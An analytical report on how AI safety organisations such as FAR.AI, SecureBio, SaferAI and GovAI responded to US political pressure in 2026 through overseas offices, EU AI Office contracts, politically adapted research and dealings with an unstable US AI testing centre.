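FAR.AI is the clearest example of an American safety group expanding overseas in 2026. On 30 July it opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) gives the group's existing relationships with two government agencies and the National University of Singapore as the main reason.

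FAR.AI was working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and promotes the technology industry, to measure how persuasive chatbots are and how they might affect vulnerable people. It had also worked with the Cyber Security Agency on the security of AI agents, and the two organizations presented a discussion paper at a conference in Singapore in 2025. It also had a research partnership with the computer scientist Mohan Kankanhalli at the university.

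This sequence fits the government-client explanation, in which the work comes first and a small office follows. Some of the work also began before the threats to American nonprofits in 2026. But FAR.AI did not say whether the agencies were paying it, so they may be closer to research partners than clients.

Recruiting for projects run from Berkeley is a less likely reason for FAR.AI to have opened its Singapore office. For at least one job, FAR.AI has required remote staff to share five working hours a day with the American west coast or Midwest, and someone in Singapore would have to work at night to do that. The office is better placed to serve people in Asia.

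FAR.AI did not mention political danger in the United States, but a group that wanted goodwill from the agencies and its own government would have had little reason to. The office's setup is more informative than this silence. FAR.AI announced no independent board or Singaporean donors, and its known funders operate mainly from the United States, so the office would struggle to survive a political attack on headquarters. Its staff could also lose access to new American models under an order like the one against Anthropic in June.

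The office could still have some value as a hedge against political risk. Its staff would know local officials, and American colleagues could work there if they had to leave the United States. FAR.AI would get these benefits at almost no extra cost once it had decided to open the office for other reasons. Nothing it has published suggests that they were the deciding factor.

### An EU contract without a European office

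Six months before the Singapore announcement, FAR.AI won work from another foreign government body without opening an office. The EU's AI Act allows the European AI Office to test general-purpose AI models and investigate serious risks from them. The Commission can then ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. In 2025 the AI Office publicly invited bids for contracts to help with this work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives their total value as €9.08 million, divided into six parts.

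In February 2026 FAR.AI announced that it would lead the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For three years its consortium will study how AI could help someone make or use such weapons. It will also build tests for those dangers and try to defeat models' safeguards. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the other members as SecureBio, an American nonprofit, and SaferAI, a French one. GovAI and two other organisations are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the part about harmful manipulation.

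The Singapore office was FAR.AI's "first physical presence outside the United States". This means FAR.AI won the EU contract, and worked on it for several months, without an office in Europe. It may have registered a European company without opening an office, but neither announcement mentions such a company. METR also has a contract with the AI Office and keeps its staff in Berkeley.

The Commission's general rules support the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095* covers a different contract from the same department, for chatbots that explain EU digital law. Organisations could bid from any country that had ratified the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, under which members open some public contracts to each other's suppliers. The contractor could work at its own premises but might have to attend meetings in Brussels.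 Bidders could use subcontractors from countries outside the agreement, provided they did not do so to evade the rules.

The United States and Singapore are both members, according to the European Commission's *Government contracts outside the EU*. Membership does not open every contract, so an American group should still check each tender. The International Trade Administration's *EU Country Commercial Guide*, a US government guide for exporters, warns that some limits apply specifically to American companies.

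The source of the money can add further restrictions. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) says the AI safety tender used money from the Digital Europe Programme. The EU closes some of that programme's sensitive work to organisations from outside Europe, and sometimes to European ones under foreign control. It evidently did not apply those limits to this tender, but the European Commission (2026) lists "tech sovereignty" among the priorities behind the programme's current plans, so a later tender could be less open. An American group might then be unable to qualify through a wholly controlled subsidiary in Brussels, because the restriction could apply to the subsidiary's owner.

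The contract would not have paid for a European office anyway. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by someone who helps companies bid for EU work, puts the budget for the weapons part at €1.8 million. That is €600,000 a year for six organisations, an average of €100,000 each. Even if FAR.AI took half, its €300,000 a year would be well below the $0.6 million assumed earlier for an overseas office, and that money would also have to pay for the research.

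SecureBio serves two governments from one country. SecureBio (2026) called the EU work its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the US government's testing centre. It can use some of the same material for both, including a test of what AI models know about virology. Having a second government client makes SecureBio less dependent on the first, and costs much less than a second office. But the European money goes to an American organisation, so if the US government stopped SecureBio from operating, the European work would stop too.

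### Who gains from European AI law

European evaluators also gained business from the AI Act, but they had to share it. SaferAI, a small Paris organisation, has three years of work in the consortium alongside larger American ones. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the part of the tender on wider harms to society, such as discrimination. It had already helped the AI Office prepare a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. Knowing the client and its procedures can therefore help as much in winning this work as specialising in AI safety.

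SaferAI has also sold its expertise outside the EU. In October 2025 the British government paid it £63,542.92 to review how the AI Security Institute assesses risk, according to an official contract notice, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025). The government held no competition, saying that only SaferAI could do the work. A French group could therefore advise the British institute from Paris, although the fee would cover less than four months' pay for one METR researcher at the lowest salary METR advertised in March.

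The AI Office may keep buying from outsiders because it has had trouble hiring its own experts. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the researcher Siddhi Pal said that few AI experts are European nationals, and that those in demand often leave for higher American pay or choose cities such as London and Paris. The European Commission (2026) expects to recruit about 40 more people to the Office on temporary contracts during 2027, including technology specialists, lawyers and paralegals. If it succeeds, the Office might need less outside help, or it might have more staff to commission and check outside tests.

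The Act could also bring evaluators paid work from AI companies. Its code of practice covers outside evaluations that the companies commission themselves, and the European Commission planned a workshop in July 2026 on how independent and well qualified those evaluators should be. An evaluator in Berkeley could meet such standards as easily as one in Paris. A requirement for European staff would give American evaluators a strong reason to open in the EU, but staff location was not among the workshop's announced subjects.

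Policy work depends more on being in Brussels than FAR.AI's contract does. The contract mostly involves research and testing, which FAR.AI can do elsewhere and present in Brussels. The Future Society, an American charity that works on AI governance in the United States and Europe, advertised for a European team on 26 August 2026. Its *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026) lists jobs at three levels of seniority, in Brussels or remote within the EU. The work includes advocacy and advising officials.

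The Future Society described its European work as well established, so the new jobs expanded an existing arm. It posted them one day before the New York Post reported the Treasury's review of tax exemptions, so that report cannot have prompted them. Earlier worries about American politics could have prompted them, but judging by the jobs, a simpler reason is that the EU has an AI law to enforce and officials who want advice on it.

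### Adapting to the government in power

An organisation that worries about a government can also change what it works on, whom it hires or how it describes its aims. After Trump won the 2024 election, some people in AI safety argued for doing this. They expected Republicans to put national security first and American economic strength second, and to resist rules that slowed the AI companies. But the party had few detailed AI policies, so they thought outsiders could still help shape its position.

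They then looked for measures that served both sides. Tighter monitoring of the chip supply chain would make smuggling to China harder and help the government learn who was building powerful AI. Better security at AI companies would protect American technology and make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. The Pentagon looked like a promising ally because it had far more money than the Commerce Department and Republicans were less likely to cut its budget. A treaty to limit AI development looked hopeless by comparison. At a minimum, they advised new projects not to propose measures that openly conflicted with American security or economic interests.

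Several organisations have since acted in line with this advice, though not necessarily because of it. CAIS built an institute for national security officials and hired a former Navy commander to run it. GovAI's recent research covers the obstacles to using AI in the US military, the economics of American data centres and AI-assisted attacks on the power grid. On 31 May and 1 June 2025, FAR.AI held a conference in Washington for more than 150 people, with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, as one of its partners. One speaker, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, hoped for an alliance "between acceleration and altruism".

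Adapting to political risk is much easier than relocating. A policy institute can change its research topics within months, and its staff keep their homes and visas. Staying may also do more good, because an organisation that moves to London in protest loses much of its influence over the government that regulates OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main objection is that an organisation can come to depend on one party's favour. Officials who welcomed it may lose an election, and their successors may regard it as partisan. Officials who stay in office can also change their minds. Part of the case for optimism in 2024 was that Elon Musk, who had long worried about AI, was close to Trump. The two fell out publicly in June 2025. In September 2026, three months after CAIS announced an institute to advise the Pentagon, the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism.

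Dependence can also affect the research. A think tank can sensibly choose topics that officials care about, but dropping a recommendation because they would dislike it is more serious. An evaluator that softened a test result for that reason would be failing at its main job. Following the advice never to oppose American economic interests comes close to this kind of self-censorship, because some safety measures would slow American companies.

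An organisation can reduce the danger by working with several parts of government and with both parties. FAR.AI's conference did this to some extent, as it had a right-leaning partner but the speakers included Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who was proposing a law to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling. GovAI's course takes people from Congress and think tanks as well as the executive branch, so some of them should still be in Washington after a change of president. Harris's experience in the Navy and on a House committee would be useful under either party.

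None of this would protect an organisation whose main aim the government rejects. A group that campaigns to halt advanced AI, for example, cannot present its goal as faster American progress. It would have to drop that goal, accept the hostility or look for a more receptive government.

### An unstable government client

A government client can change quickly. By October 2026, the US government's testing centre, the former AI Safety Institute, had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

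Its leadership changed even faster. In April 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, left after less than a week. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), the Washington Post's sources said the administration had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had been a senior science official in Trump's first administration and had no connection to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). No public reason was available at the time.

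Meanwhile, control of the centre was shifting to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

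In early November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported that critics feared the centre might soften its findings on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons to suit the technology industry. Their fear was about future findings and does not show that officials had altered any.

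An evaluator working for the centre would have seen two directors leave in about three months and the post then stay vacant until at least November. Burns's departure is especially worrying for evaluators because many of them employ former AI company staff. If a director could lose his post over a past job at Anthropic, officials could also become wary of a contractor's staff.

This instability weakens the case for opening a Washington office to serve one agency, but hardly affects the case for having an office in the city. The three officials who moved to the White House would still have been a short taxi ride from a Washington office. A group whose staff know people in Congress, the Pentagon and several departments can follow responsibility for AI as it moves between them. A group in London would find this harder, and might learn about a reorganisation from the news.

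### Does political change repel organisations or attract them?

Political change mostly drew these organisations closer to governments. In 2026 the US government attacked some of the people who worry about AI, but it also took much more control over the release of AI models, as the June order against Anthropic showed. The more a government can decide, the more a policy institute gains from being near it, even if some officials are hostile. GovAI and CAIS expanded in Washington, and FAR.AI opened in Singapore and kept its American base.

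Being near a government appeals to some groups more than others. A think tank that studies military AI can expect meetings with this administration, while a group that campaigns against the AI companies can expect fewer meetings and a greater risk of attack. The campaign group might still stay to be near Congress, or put new staff in Brussels, where it could try to influence an existing AI law. None of the organisations covered here is a protest group, so their choices are poor evidence of what one would do.

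CAIS and FAR.AI also made their announcements before the Treasury's reported review in August and the attacks in September. GovAI knew about both when it announced its plans, and wrote that it was in Washington "for the long term". It has not yet hired most of the researchers it wants there, so it can still slow down if the political danger grows.
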